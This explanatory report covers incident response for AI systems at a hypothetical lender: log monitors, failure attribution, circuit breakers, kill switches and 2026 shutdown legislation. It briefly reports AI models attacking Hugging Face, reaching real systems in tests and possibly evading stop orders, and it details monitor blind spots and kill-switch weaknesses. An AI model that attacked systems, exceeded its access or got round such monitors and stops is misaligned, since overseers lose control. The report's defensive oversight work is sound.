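Nobody can read every step that a large number of agents take, so companies increasingly use AI models to read the logs and flag suspicious cases. According to the newsletter AiNews, OpenAI says one such monitor reviews tens of millions of records from internal coding agents and flags problems within 30 minutes. The monitor reportedly found every incident that employees had reported, and others they had missed. This is OpenAI's own account, and the number of problems that both the employees and the monitor missed is unknown.

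The cost depends on how much the monitor reads. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day on an AI-assisted review of about 50 petabytes of past records, according to Information Age. The lender has far less to review. If its agent handles 1,000 conversations a day and the monitor costs five cents per conversation, the lender pays 50 euros a day.

False alarms are a bigger concern. Suppose two of the 1,000 conversations contain a wrongful refund, and the monitor flags 90% of the wrongful cases and 2% of the others. It would flag about 22 conversations a day, and only about two of them would contain wrongful refunds. A member of staff who spends six minutes on each can check them all in just over two hours. With ten million conversations a day, the same error rates would produce about 200,000 false alarms a day, too many for people to check.

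The monitor also misses one wrongful refund every five days on average. Staff who read 50 randomly chosen unflagged conversations a day would find one of these refunds only about every 100 days. They can test the monitor faster by giving it 100 old or invented conversations that they know to be faulty and counting how many it flags.

These tests should include types of fault that the monitor's developers have not seen. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at detecting that kind of behaviour. Good results on the July records are therefore only weak evidence of how well the monitors would detect unfamiliar faults. The lender should also run the agent and its monitor on different language models.

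Staff should decide in advance what a flag does. At the lender, it could hold the refund until a person has read the conversation. A false alarm would then delay one customer's refund by a few hours, while the agent could keep answering other customers.

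## Finding which component is at fault

An alarm shows the lender's staff that something has gone wrong and where the effect became visible. They still have to find the component that caused the problem before they know what to switch off.

### Why an alarm seldom names its cause

Errors pass from one component to the next, so when the document reader misreads an income, the alarm goes off at the scoring model. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem among agents, where the step that exposes a failure may only be passing on an earlier mistake. A failed run can also contain mistakes that look just as suspicious but did no harm because a later step corrected them.

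Several components may have changed shortly before the alarm. Suppose each of the lender's six components changes once a month, on a random day, and staff take four days to notice a fault in one of them. The chance that at least one of the other five changed in the same four days is 1 − (26/30)⁵, or about 51%.

Outputs can also vary between runs, so a rerun may succeed even if nobody has fixed anything. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured this in a simulated back office of an online retailer. They returned each of 62 failed agent runs to a random earlier step and let the agent continue from the same action. The agent then completed the task 27.7% of the time. If an engineer changes a setting and the task succeeds on a single rerun, that is therefore weak evidence that the change fixed the fault.

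### Tracing the lender's fault in five steps

1. Compare affected cases with unaffected ones.
2. List what changed shortly before the fault.
3. Follow one affected case through its trace.
4. Rerun the cases with one component replaced at a time.
5. Confirm the result on fresh cases.

Suppose the scoring model normally estimates a default risk above 30% for 600 applicants a day. One Tuesday, the number rises to 720, about five standard deviations above normal. The scoring model looks faulty because it produced the estimates and the lender installed a retrained version the night before.

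Staff first compare the half of applicants who send a photograph of their payslip with the half who send a PDF. High-risk estimates have risen from 300 to 420 in the photograph group and stayed at 300 in the PDF group. The scoring model never receives the file type, so staff now suspect the document reader. This is only a hint, because people who send photographs may, for example, be younger, and the retrained model may treat young applicants differently.

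The list of changes includes an update to the reader and the retrained scoring model. The lender installed both on Monday night, so investigators can't tell from the timing which one is at fault. The list should also include routine changes to servers, prompts and suppliers' models. At Knight Capital, for example, a new installation brought nine-year-old code back into use.

Next, staff open the trace of one refused applicant who sent a photograph and compare each value with its source, starting from the beginning. They are looking for the earliest wrong value, because everything after it may be a correct response to bad data. The payslip shows 2,400 euros, but the reader returned 240. The scoring model estimated a risk of 31% from that figure, which is reasonable for such a low income. However, the reader misreads about 200 applications a day even when it works normally, and this could be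 one of them.

The rerun settles the matter. Staff send all of Tuesday's 20,000 applications through a copy of the platform that can't issue decisions, using four combinations of versions:

| Document reader | Scoring model | Applicants with a risk above 30% |
|---|---|---|
| New | New | 720 |
| Previous | New | 602 |
| New | Previous | 717 |
| Previous | Previous | 600 |

Restoring the previous reader removes 118 of the 120 extra cases, and restoring the previous scoring model removes three. If each replacement alone had brought the number down to 600, the fault would lie in the combination of the two new versions. For example, the new reader might return yearly incomes, which only the new scoring model handles incorrectly. If restoring both had left the number at 720, staff would have to look at something all the versions share, such as a data feed.

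Staff should rerun the whole day's applications, not just the 720 high-risk ones. The number above 30% among those 720 can only fall, so even a harmless replacement would appear to help.

Investigators should also check that a rerun with nothing changed matches the log of the original run, because reruns can agree with one another and still differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They saved a test environment for agents in 24 states and restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every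 restored run matched the original.

When a component's outputs vary between runs, staff need to rerun each version many times. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) repeats a step under the same conditions and compares the distributions of outcomes. Canale and Soulis subtract the success rate of unchanged reruns from the success rate of altered ones. If the lender's current agent handles a complaint correctly in 6 of 20 reruns (30%) and its previous agent does so in 16 of 20 (80%), switching back to the previous agent accounts for an improvement of 50 percentage points.

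Staff have so far formed and tested their suspicion on the same day's applications, so the last step is to rule out coincidence by testing it on new ones. On Wednesday, they give 500 new photographs to both versions of the reader, and clerks type in the true incomes. If all 400 extra misreadings were among the 10,000 daily photographs, the error rate for photographs rose from the usual 1% to 5%. Staff should then find about 25 misreadings by the new version and 5 by the previous one. At one minute per payslip, eight clerks need about an hour.

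### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users of Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the software and servers that run its models. The first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and the company did not start investigating until late August.

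| Fault | What users saw | Where it occurred | From start to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Worse answers, often repeatedly for the same person | Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's own service and two cloud platforms | 30 days (5 August to 4 September), and 12 more to finish installing the repair on Anthropic's own service |
| Wrong setting on some servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's own service only | 8 days (25 August to 2 September) |
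| Bug in a compiler, which translates code for the chips | The same prompt could work once and fail the next time | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's own service only | About 9 days for Haiku 3.5 and 17 for Opus 3 |

The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long texts. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

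Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy tests. An overall average can hide a fault that affects few requests. As a rough example, suppose misrouted requests get a correct answer 70% of the time instead of 80%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, overall accuracy falls by 0.08 percentage points, while chance moves the score on a 1,000-question test by about 1.3 points. Testing each type of server separately would reveal the 10-point gap. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

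The causes could be told apart by their symptoms and by the models and platforms they affected. Foreign characters were easy to recognise, and they did not appear on the two cloud platforms, which narrowed the search to Anthropic's own service. The compiler bug was much harder to isolate because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

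The compiler bug also shows why a list of recent changes can mislead. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. They removed it the following August, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The removal exposed an older bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. Anthropic then switched to an exact method. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September, eight days after the repair for Haiku 3.5. Once staff have found a faulty part, they should check everything else that uses it.

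### Identifying the agent that caused a failure

Agents pass one another written text, so finding the first mistake often means reading a long log. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could find it this way. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, but 58 of the failures come from one that experts built by hand.

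Three experts spent 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. They defined this step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They were unsure about 15–30% of their initial judgements and settled these by discussion.

The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It was best at identifying the agent at fault when it read a whole log at once, with 53.5% accuracy. It was best at finding the exact step when it judged the log one step at a time, but its accuracy was only 14.2%. Accuracy on steps fell to nearly zero for the longest logs, which had around 100 steps. The results were more useful in aggregate, since each method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in the hand-built system.

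Newer methods first work out which steps used which earlier results. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, give an example in which one agent retrieves a film ranking, a second overlooks a film in it, and the final answer is five instead of six. Their method follows the wrong count back to the second agent. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses a graph, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, test 1,140 longer failures. The best results are:

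| Failures | Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When, systems built by an algorithm | *Adaptive Influence Graphs* | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built system | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 51.1% | 24.1% |

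The high scores on Who&When Pro owe much to its design. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. A language model given the whole log found the exact step where the error occurred in 69.7% of these runs, but the same model did so in only 17.9% of runs in the original Who&When. Real faults can overlap, as Anthropic's did, but *AgentTrace* (2026), a method for deployed systems, leaves simultaneous causes to future work.

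Complete logs make it easier to find the step that caused a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 220 failures, including everything each agent received and produced. With full records and the correct answer to the task, its main method found the exact step at fault in 30% of cases. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, it found it in 17%. Letting the method rerun parts of the system raised the full-record result only to 33%.

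### Whether attribution justifies an automatic stop

These results would not justify automatically stopping an agent after a single failure. At 72.3% accuracy, the software would stop the wrong agent and leave the faulty one running in about 28 of 100 failures. It may also identify the right agent for the wrong reason. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o identified the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built system's failures but the right step in only 6.9%.

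The benchmarks also start from runs that researchers already know have failed, whereas an automatic stop would have to work without that knowledge. Canale and Soulis tested this by letting five models watch runs as they happened and replace one action in each. Of 25 runs that were going to succeed, each model intervened needlessly in one to eight. At the lowest rate, 4%, a system handling 1,000 conversations a day would make about 40 unnecessary stops daily. With only 25 runs, the true rate could be much higher.

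A model that was good at explaining failures was not necessarily good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the agents' success rate by 45.2 percentage points when it was given the whole failed run, but by only 30.6 points when it monitored the same runs live.

Attribution across many failures is more promising. If a method is right 72% of the time and its errors are independent, then across 20 failures with the same cause, it has about a 97% chance of identifying the right agent in a majority of them. In practice, it may repeat the same error in all 20. If the lender ran several agents, it could first investigate the agent identified most often, or require human approval for that agent's actions in the meantime. Staff should confirm the cause with reruns before stopping the agent for longer. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a log can't distinguish a cause from something that merely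 happened alongside the failure.

### Inventories of components

A list of recent changes is only as good as the lender's knowledge of what it runs. A software bill of materials is an inventory of the parts in a piece of software, with their versions and suppliers. Companies use it to find out quickly which of their products contain a part with a newly discovered flaw. The Japan AI Safety Institute includes a version for AI among the elements that support incident response. It extends the list to models and data, and the lender's might begin like this:

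| Component | Model | Data and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader 3.2 | Supplier's language model, fixed version of 4 August | Extraction prompt 12 |
| Credit-scoring model 4.8 | The lender's own | Borrower data of August 2026 |
| Customer-service agent 2.4 | Same supplier's language model, "latest" | Prompt 31, fee table of 1 September |

A dependency map shows that the reader and the agent share a supplier, and the inventory shows which version each uses. Suppose the supplier releases a new model on a Friday night. The lender has changed nothing, but the agent switches to the new model because its inventory entry is set to "latest", and the reader keeps the old one. If the agent then starts refunding the wrong fees and the reader works as before, the supplier's release is the most likely cause. Staff can test this by rerunning Friday night's conversations with the agent fixed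 to the old version, if the supplier still offers it.

Every night, software can compare the inventory of what should be running with the audit trail of what did run, and report any difference.

Neither record shows a change that leaves the model's name the same. During Anthropic's three faults, a customer's records would have shown "Sonnet 4" throughout. The lender can detect such a change by giving the reader the same 500 payslips every day, all with known incomes. The reader would normally misread about 5 of them, but about 15 with the fault. If the supplier's model is also available through another company's platform, staff can send the payslips there too. Better results from the second platform would suggest that the fault is in how the supplier runs the model rather than in the model itself.

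### When to stop a wider group first

Tracing takes time, and the document reader's fault costs 60,000 euros a day. On Tuesday, staff know that two components changed overnight but not which one is faulty. They could restore the previous versions of both at once. Fixing the fault means restoring the previous reader anyway, so the only extra cost comes from running last month's scoring model for a day. If that model gets an extra 0.1% of applications wrong, the 20 extra mistakes cost about 8,300 euros at the earlier average of 417 euros each, far less than another day of the fault.

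Stopping the whole platform would be a poor choice here, because it would give up about 33,000 euros an hour to avoid a loss of 2,500. The group of components to stop should include only those that changed recently or share a suspect resource, and each should have a working replacement. A wider stop makes sense when the harm is fast or hard to reverse. Knight Capital, for example, lost about $10 million a minute while its technicians looked for the cause.

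Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution.

A group stop removes the symptom without identifying the cause, so staff still need the reruns on stored applications. They can then restart the components one at a time, beginning with the one least likely to be at fault, and wait long enough after each restart for a fault to show. In the first hour after the scoring model restarts, a fault of the same size would add only 5 high-risk cases to the usual 25, an increase that could easily be due to chance. After half a day, it would have added 60 to the usual 300, an increase of about 3.5 standard deviations. If the number stays near 300, the retrained scoring model can keep running while engineers repair the new reader.

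## Stopping one component without stopping the platform

Once the lender's staff have traced a fault, they must decide how much to switch off. They can refuse a single refund, close the whole platform or choose something in between. A wider stop is more likely to include the fault, but it also halts more work that was going well. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses "kill switch" for any mechanism that rapidly shuts down a process that seems to be causing harm. It advises policymakers to look for the least disruptive mechanism that will halt the incident, and to ask who controls it and how anyone will verify that it worked.

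### From one request to the whole service

The speeds in this table are rough estimates for a platform whose engineers built the switches in advance.

| What stops | Mechanism | Speed | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, such as a refund of 900 euros | The gateway refuses it | Immediate | The same conversation and everything else |
| One session, such as a conversation that contains hidden instructions | The gateway refuses everything further from that conversation | Seconds | All other conversations |
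| One tool, such as refunds | A setting removes the tool | Seconds | The agent still answers questions |
| One agent | Staff withdraw its credentials | Seconds to an hour | Lending, while staff answer customers |
| One model version, such as the new document reader | Staff restore the previous version (rollback) | Minutes | Everything, with an older reader |
| One customer group, such as applicants from one broker | A setting sends the group to a fallback or a queue | Seconds to minutes | Service for everyone else |
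| The whole service | The connecting software accepts no new work | Seconds, but often hours to restart | Existing loans |

A gateway is software that all of a component's requests must pass through. At the lender, the agent's harness is the gateway. A setting is a stored value that software reads while it runs, so staff can change it without installing anything. AWS's *AGENTREL01-BP02 Establish modular, fault-isolated layers*, a guide for companies that build agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends such a setting for each non-critical ability, so that staff can turn off one unreliable tool and keep the rest of the agent running.

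Switching off only part of the agent can save a lot of work. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 daily conversations involve a refund, and an employee would need six minutes to handle each conversation. The lender would need two employees if it switched off only refunds and 15 if it switched off the whole agent.

Withdrawing credentials, the keys or passwords that give an agent access to other systems, works even if the agent's own software ignores an order to stop, because the payment system then rejects its requests. But it may not take effect immediately, because many systems accept a temporary pass until it expires, without checking whether it has been cancelled. If the lender issues passes that last an hour, an agent can go on paying refunds for up to an hour after staff withdraw its access. Five-minute passes cut this delay to at most five minutes. A security specialist quoted in IT Brew's *Why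 an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommends short-lived passes, which expire unless renewed, so that agents don't run forever.

Staff can roll back a component for only one group of documents. In the fault they traced, the new document reader misread photographs of payslips but not PDFs. They could send only the photographs to the previous version and keep using the new one for PDFs, which is useful if it reads them better.

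A platform can stop one group only if it knows who belongs to that group. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so in practice the order shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The lender could face the same problem if a broker's applications arrived without the broker's name.

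Several companies now sell kill switches for AI agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product that, according to its vendor, can halt a request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, even if the agent tries to evade the order. The Indian Express reports that CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, launched a switch on 3 November 2026 that it says can terminate an agent, prevent it from restarting and cut off its network access. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another cybersecurity company, says the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. Parnes has a commercial interest in this claim, but the modest accuracy of automatic attribution supports it.

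Staff also need evidence that a stop has worked. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. Agents that work as a team should go through the drill together, because testing them one at a time can miss what they can do together. The lender could attempt a one-cent test refund with the withdrawn credentials and confirm that the payment system rejects it.

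### Circuit breakers

A person may need several minutes to reach any of these switches. A faulty agent issuing one 200-euro refund a second would use up its daily limit of 12,000 euros in one minute. A circuit breaker is faster because it automatically cuts off calls to a component when failures pass a set threshold. The engineer Michael Nygard popularised the idea in his 2007 book *Release It!* The name comes from the household device that cuts the power when a wire carries too much current. As in an electrical circuit, "closed" means that calls go through normally.

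The lender could set these limits for its new document reader:

| State | Where applications go | When the state changes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | To the new reader | It opens when 10 of the last 20 calls have failed |
| Open | To the previous reader | It becomes half-open after five minutes |
| Half-open | The next five to the new reader, the rest to the previous one | It closes if all five succeed and opens again at the first failure |

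About 14 applications arrive each minute. Suppose the new reader crashes at 10:00.

1. By about 10:01, ten calls have failed. The breaker opens, and the connecting software sends those ten applications and all later ones to the previous reader.
2. At 10:06, the breaker becomes half-open and tries one application on the new reader. The call fails, so the breaker opens again.
3. At 10:09, engineers repair the new reader.
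4. At 10:11, the breaker becomes half-open again. Five applications succeed within about 20 seconds, and it closes.

Roughly 140 applications arrived while the breaker was open, but only 11 calls failed and nobody had to apply again.

Without a breaker, a slow component can delay healthy ones. If the reader hangs and each call waits 30 seconds for an answer, seven calls are waiting at any time. If the connecting software can keep only five calls open, applications queue, including those that need only the pricing model. The AWS guide therefore recommends that the caller stop waiting and use a fallback once errors become frequent.

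This breaker would not have caught the misread payslips, because it counts a wrong answer that arrives on time as a success. The lender could add a second limit that opens the breaker after eight extracted incomes below 500 euros within an hour. With the digit-dropping fault, about 13 such incomes arrive each hour, so the breaker would open after about 36 minutes, by which time the fault would have cost 1,500 euros. In normal operation, about one arrives each hour. If they arrive independently, chance alone would open the breaker about once in five years.

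If the second limit trips the breaker, staff should find the cause and then close the breaker themselves, rather than relying on five test applications. Even with the fault, only 1.6% of applications show an income below 500 euros, so there is a 92% chance that none of the five would show one (0.984⁵) and the breaker would close and let the fault continue.

Outsiders may also try to open a breaker on purpose. Someone who uploads ten damaged images in a row could switch all applicants to the older reader. The breaker should therefore ignore files that the connecting software recognises as damaged.

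### Half-finished work

The document reader can stop at any moment without leaving much behind, since an unread application simply stays in the queue. An agent that takes actions may be halfway through a task. Suppose the customer-service agent refunds a fee of 30 euros:

| Last step before the stop | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|
| The harness notes that it is about to refund 30 euros | No money has moved |
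| The payment system sends the money | The customer has 30 euros, but her account shows no refund |
| The harness records the refund in her account | The books are right, but nobody has told her |
| The agent tells her | The task is complete |

If the agent is stopped after the second step, then when it restarts it looks up her account, finds two fees and no refund, and pays her again. A clerk who takes over the case could make the same mistake.

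A unique request number prevents the second payment. The harness assigns and stores the number before it requests a refund, and the payment system saves the number with the result. If another request arrives with the same number, the payment system returns the earlier result instead of paying again. The harness can then complete the missing entry in the customer's account.

Each refund must keep the same request number on every attempt. If the fee has the number F-3310, the request number could be "refund F-3310". A random number that the harness generates at each attempt gives no protection against duplicate refunds. Payment systems may also delete old numbers, perhaps after a day, so if the agent has been off for a weekend, staff should compare its stored requests with the bank statement before they restart it.

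Some tasks need a compensating action, which corrects the effect of a completed step. *Sagas*, a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, describes this method for databases. It splits a long task into short steps and pairs each with another step that compensates for it. For example, the agent might move a customer's payment date by cancelling her old direct debit and setting up a new one. If it stops after the cancellation, the lender collects nothing and she appears to miss a payment. The compensating action is to restore the old direct debit.

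A compensating action adds a new entry and leaves the old one in the audit trail, but it cannot undo everything. If the agent has told a customer that her loan is paid off, the lender can only send a correction, and she may already have spent the money. It is safer to put irreversible steps at the end of a task.

The lender can also avoid much half-finished work by choosing a gentle stop, in which the harness lets each current step finish, including its entry in the books, but starts no new one. This usually takes seconds. Staff need an abrupt stop only if the current step is itself harmful, such as a payment to a thief. If a conversation lasts six minutes on average, about four are in progress at any time, so even an abrupt stop leaves few cases to check by hand.

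### Failing closed and failing open

When a checking system breaks down, whether to fail open (let requests through) or fail closed (refuse them) depends on what an unchecked request can do. The fraud filter and the customer-service agent therefore need different rules.

| One hour without the check | Fail open | Fail closed |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud filter | About four fraudulent loans, or 12,500 euros | About 333 loans forgone, or 33,000 euros |
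| Limits on the agent's refunds | Up to 720,000 euros, at 200 euros a second | About four customers wait longer for a refund |

These figures are based on 100 fraudulent applications a day at 3,000 euros each, as before. For the fraud filter, failing open is cheaper than failing closed until there are more than about 267 fraudulent applications a day. Fraudsters could reach that number quickly if they had crashed the filter themselves. Holding the money on conditionally approved loans is still better than either.

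The agent's refunds should fail closed because delaying them does very little harm. The choice is harder for its answers. Suppose another filter checks the agent's messages for false statements about fees. If that filter goes down, failing open might let the agent give advice as wrong as the Air Canada chatbot's, while failing closed would leave about 42 messages an hour unanswered. Until the filter is restored, the agent could reply with links to the lender's policy pages and leave anything else to staff.

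After its 2025 outages, Cloudflare set out to review how each of its services behaves when another fails. For some services, it expected to let customers choose between failing open and failing closed. A bank and a news site might reasonably choose differently.

The switch also needs a rule for what happens when it fails. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI's Control Room, announced on 9 November 2026, covers model jobs across the company's research infrastructure, while its customer services use other shutdown systems. OpenAI says the system prevents further model output within 35 seconds of a stop order and fails closed, so every request is refused if Control Room is down. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a stopped job may keep running without model output, and that OpenAI has disclosed no independent test results.

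If every component at a lender needed permission from a central switch that was available 99.9% of the time, the switch would add almost nine hours of downtime a year. Research jobs can wait for a switch to recover, but loan applicants may go to a competitor. The lender could require the switch's permission for refunds but let its document reader continue under its last valid permission when the switch is down.

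### When the off switch causes the outage

An off switch is also software, and using it can break a platform, as happened at Cloudflare on 5 December 2025. The same kind of mistake could occur when staff stop a model, although the part that Cloudflare's engineers switched off was not an AI component, unlike the bot-detection module in the November outage.

Cloudflare's proxy applies lists of rules to each request. Most rules block a request, log it or skip a check, but an "execute" rule starts another list of rules. That day, engineers switched off an internal test tool that used an execute rule. The tool could not handle a change they were making to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular software framework.

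According to Cloudflare, the staff followed the standard procedure for the switch. The proxy correctly skipped the "execute" rule, but later code still tried to read the rule's results. There were none, so the code crashed and customers' websites returned errors. A newer version of the proxy, written in a programming language that prevents this type of error, kept working.

The change took effect at 08:47 and reached the whole network a minute later. Staff declared an incident at 08:50 after automatic alerts and reversed the change at 09:11. Traffic recovered within a minute. Staff had identified the problem soon after the change, but Cloudflare later acknowledged that security controls slowed their access to the tools they needed to fix it.

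The lender's connecting software requires a fraud risk value for every application. Unless it can mark that value as missing, it could crash in the same way when staff switch off the fraud filter.

Engineers can test this on a copy of the platform by switching off each component in turn and sending through a day's applications. Six components need six tests, and every pair another 15. When the harm is slow, staff can also try the switch on part of the real traffic first. During a ten-minute trial on 5% of applications, the reader's fault continues in the other 95%, which costs about 400 euros. The lender would forgo 33,000 euros if the whole platform were down for an hour. If an agent is paying out money every second, the lender has to accept the risk and stop it everywhere at once.

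### Existing rules on shutdown

Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so staff can identify which orders to cancel and leave the rest in place. Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, and Knight Capital's loss came from trades that its router had already made.

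US rules are less direct. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight under its market access rule, which requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits but does not require a kill switch. In 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, proposed requiring one, but it withdrew the proposal in 2020.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, including the lender's credit-scoring model. Human overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. RiskTemplate's *AI Kill Switch* (2026), a guide for risk managers, calls Article 14 the most explicit legal requirement for human override. The trading regulation is more precise, however, because Article 14 sets no time limit and leaves open whether overseers must be able to stop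 part of a system. For an agent, a "safe state" would presumably mean one without half-finished payments.

The AI assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, fills part of this gap by requiring that subfunctions can be shut down. The lender would need to be able to switch off refunds without switching off the agent. The catalogue is a guide for assessing AI applications, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

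### The 2026 dispute over compulsory kill switches

Politicians in several places have considered requiring developers of the most powerful models to build kill switches. In the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, and suspend a single account, user or pattern of use.

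The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than $100 million of computing, according to *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* (Tom's Hardware). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) puts the maximum penalties at $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and $20 million a day for defying an order.

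Lieu argues that an emergency is the wrong time to invent a procedure, and that the bill would restrict a model first and shut it down only as a last resort. Commerce's June order to Anthropic supports his argument, since it was aimed at some users but ended up stopping access for everyone. But the bill alone would not have solved that problem, because Anthropic could have suspended any account it identified and still not have known which accounts belonged to foreigners.

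Other proposals are less developed or have failed. A US Senate bill announced in September would introduce an "emergency button". That month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a panel of experts to draft safety guidance and consider a kill switch. In the UK, the government rejected an amendment by Lord Clement-Jones to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, the government's reasons were that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people elsewhere from building or misusing them.

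Helen Toner, who heads the Georgetown centre where Feldgoise and colleagues work, shares the UK's objection about reach. She told Fox News that no single switch could solve every problem, because AI systems can run on computers outside US control. NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* reports that she still sees value in emergency stops at different layers. Feldgoise and colleagues list layers from software and networks to chips and data centres. Each layer has narrow and broad options, such as blocking one internet address or many. The organisation that controls a switch may not be the one that developed the model.

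Cutting the electricity is the bluntest of these options, and not necessarily the fastest. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026) concludes that US officials could not lawfully cut the power quickly enough. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on on-site backup power. The paper criticises current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than on how to stop it.

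Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), argues that the switch would itself be dangerous. Cloudflare's outage supports the milder claim that an untested switch can do damage. It also shows that staff can reverse such a mistake within half an hour, even when security controls slow them down.

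A different objection is that companies should first restrict what agents can reach. The TechRadar article, whose author works for the software company ThoughtSpot, says that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, and that shutting them all down could cause more harm than one misbehaving agent. It recommends instead that companies be able to withdraw one agent's access to a particular system and know which models and suppliers each application depends on. It adds that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented the incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real systems during tests, because a misconfigured test environment caused them.

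This argument is strong for agents. A refund limit of 12,000 euros a day works even if nobody notices a fault, but a kill switch is useless until somebody does. OpenAI did not begin to investigate the Hugging Face attack until 19 July, so a minister's kill switch would have made no difference before then. But limiting permissions has little effect on a component that only returns answers. The document reader can cost the lender 60,000 euros a day with access only to payslips, and staff can stop those losses only by switching to another version.

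The House bill could apply to the lender's supplier, though not to the lender itself, which doesn't develop large models. The document reader and the customer-service agent both use that supplier's language model. A federal shutdown order would stop both on the same day, along with any older version that runs on the same model. The lender should ask whether the supplier could suspend one customer or one model without stopping the rest, and should keep at least one way of reading payslips that doesn't depend on that supplier.

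## Deciding to stop, keeping evidence and restarting

When an alarm sounds, staff usually have to decide whether to use a switch before they know if the fault is real. If they let the component run, the expected loss is the probability of a real fault (p) multiplied by the harm that a stop would prevent (H). If they stop it, they bear the cost of stopping (C) whether or not the fault was real. Stopping is therefore the cheaper choice when:

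p × H > C, or p > C / H

### The probability the lender needs

Suppose the lender's previous document reader can't read some newer types of payslip. If staff switch back to it, clerks have to read those payslips by hand, and some applicants go elsewhere instead of waiting. The lender loses 2% of its 8,000 daily approvals, or 160 loans, which costs it 16,000 euros a day. The suspected fault would cost 60,000 euros a day if it is real, so staff should switch if they think the chance of that is at least 27%.

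| What staff stop | Cost a day | Harm prevented a day if the fault is real | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New document reader | 16,000 euros | 60,000 euros | 27% |
| Agent's refunds | 400 euros for two employees | Up to 12,000 euros | 3% |
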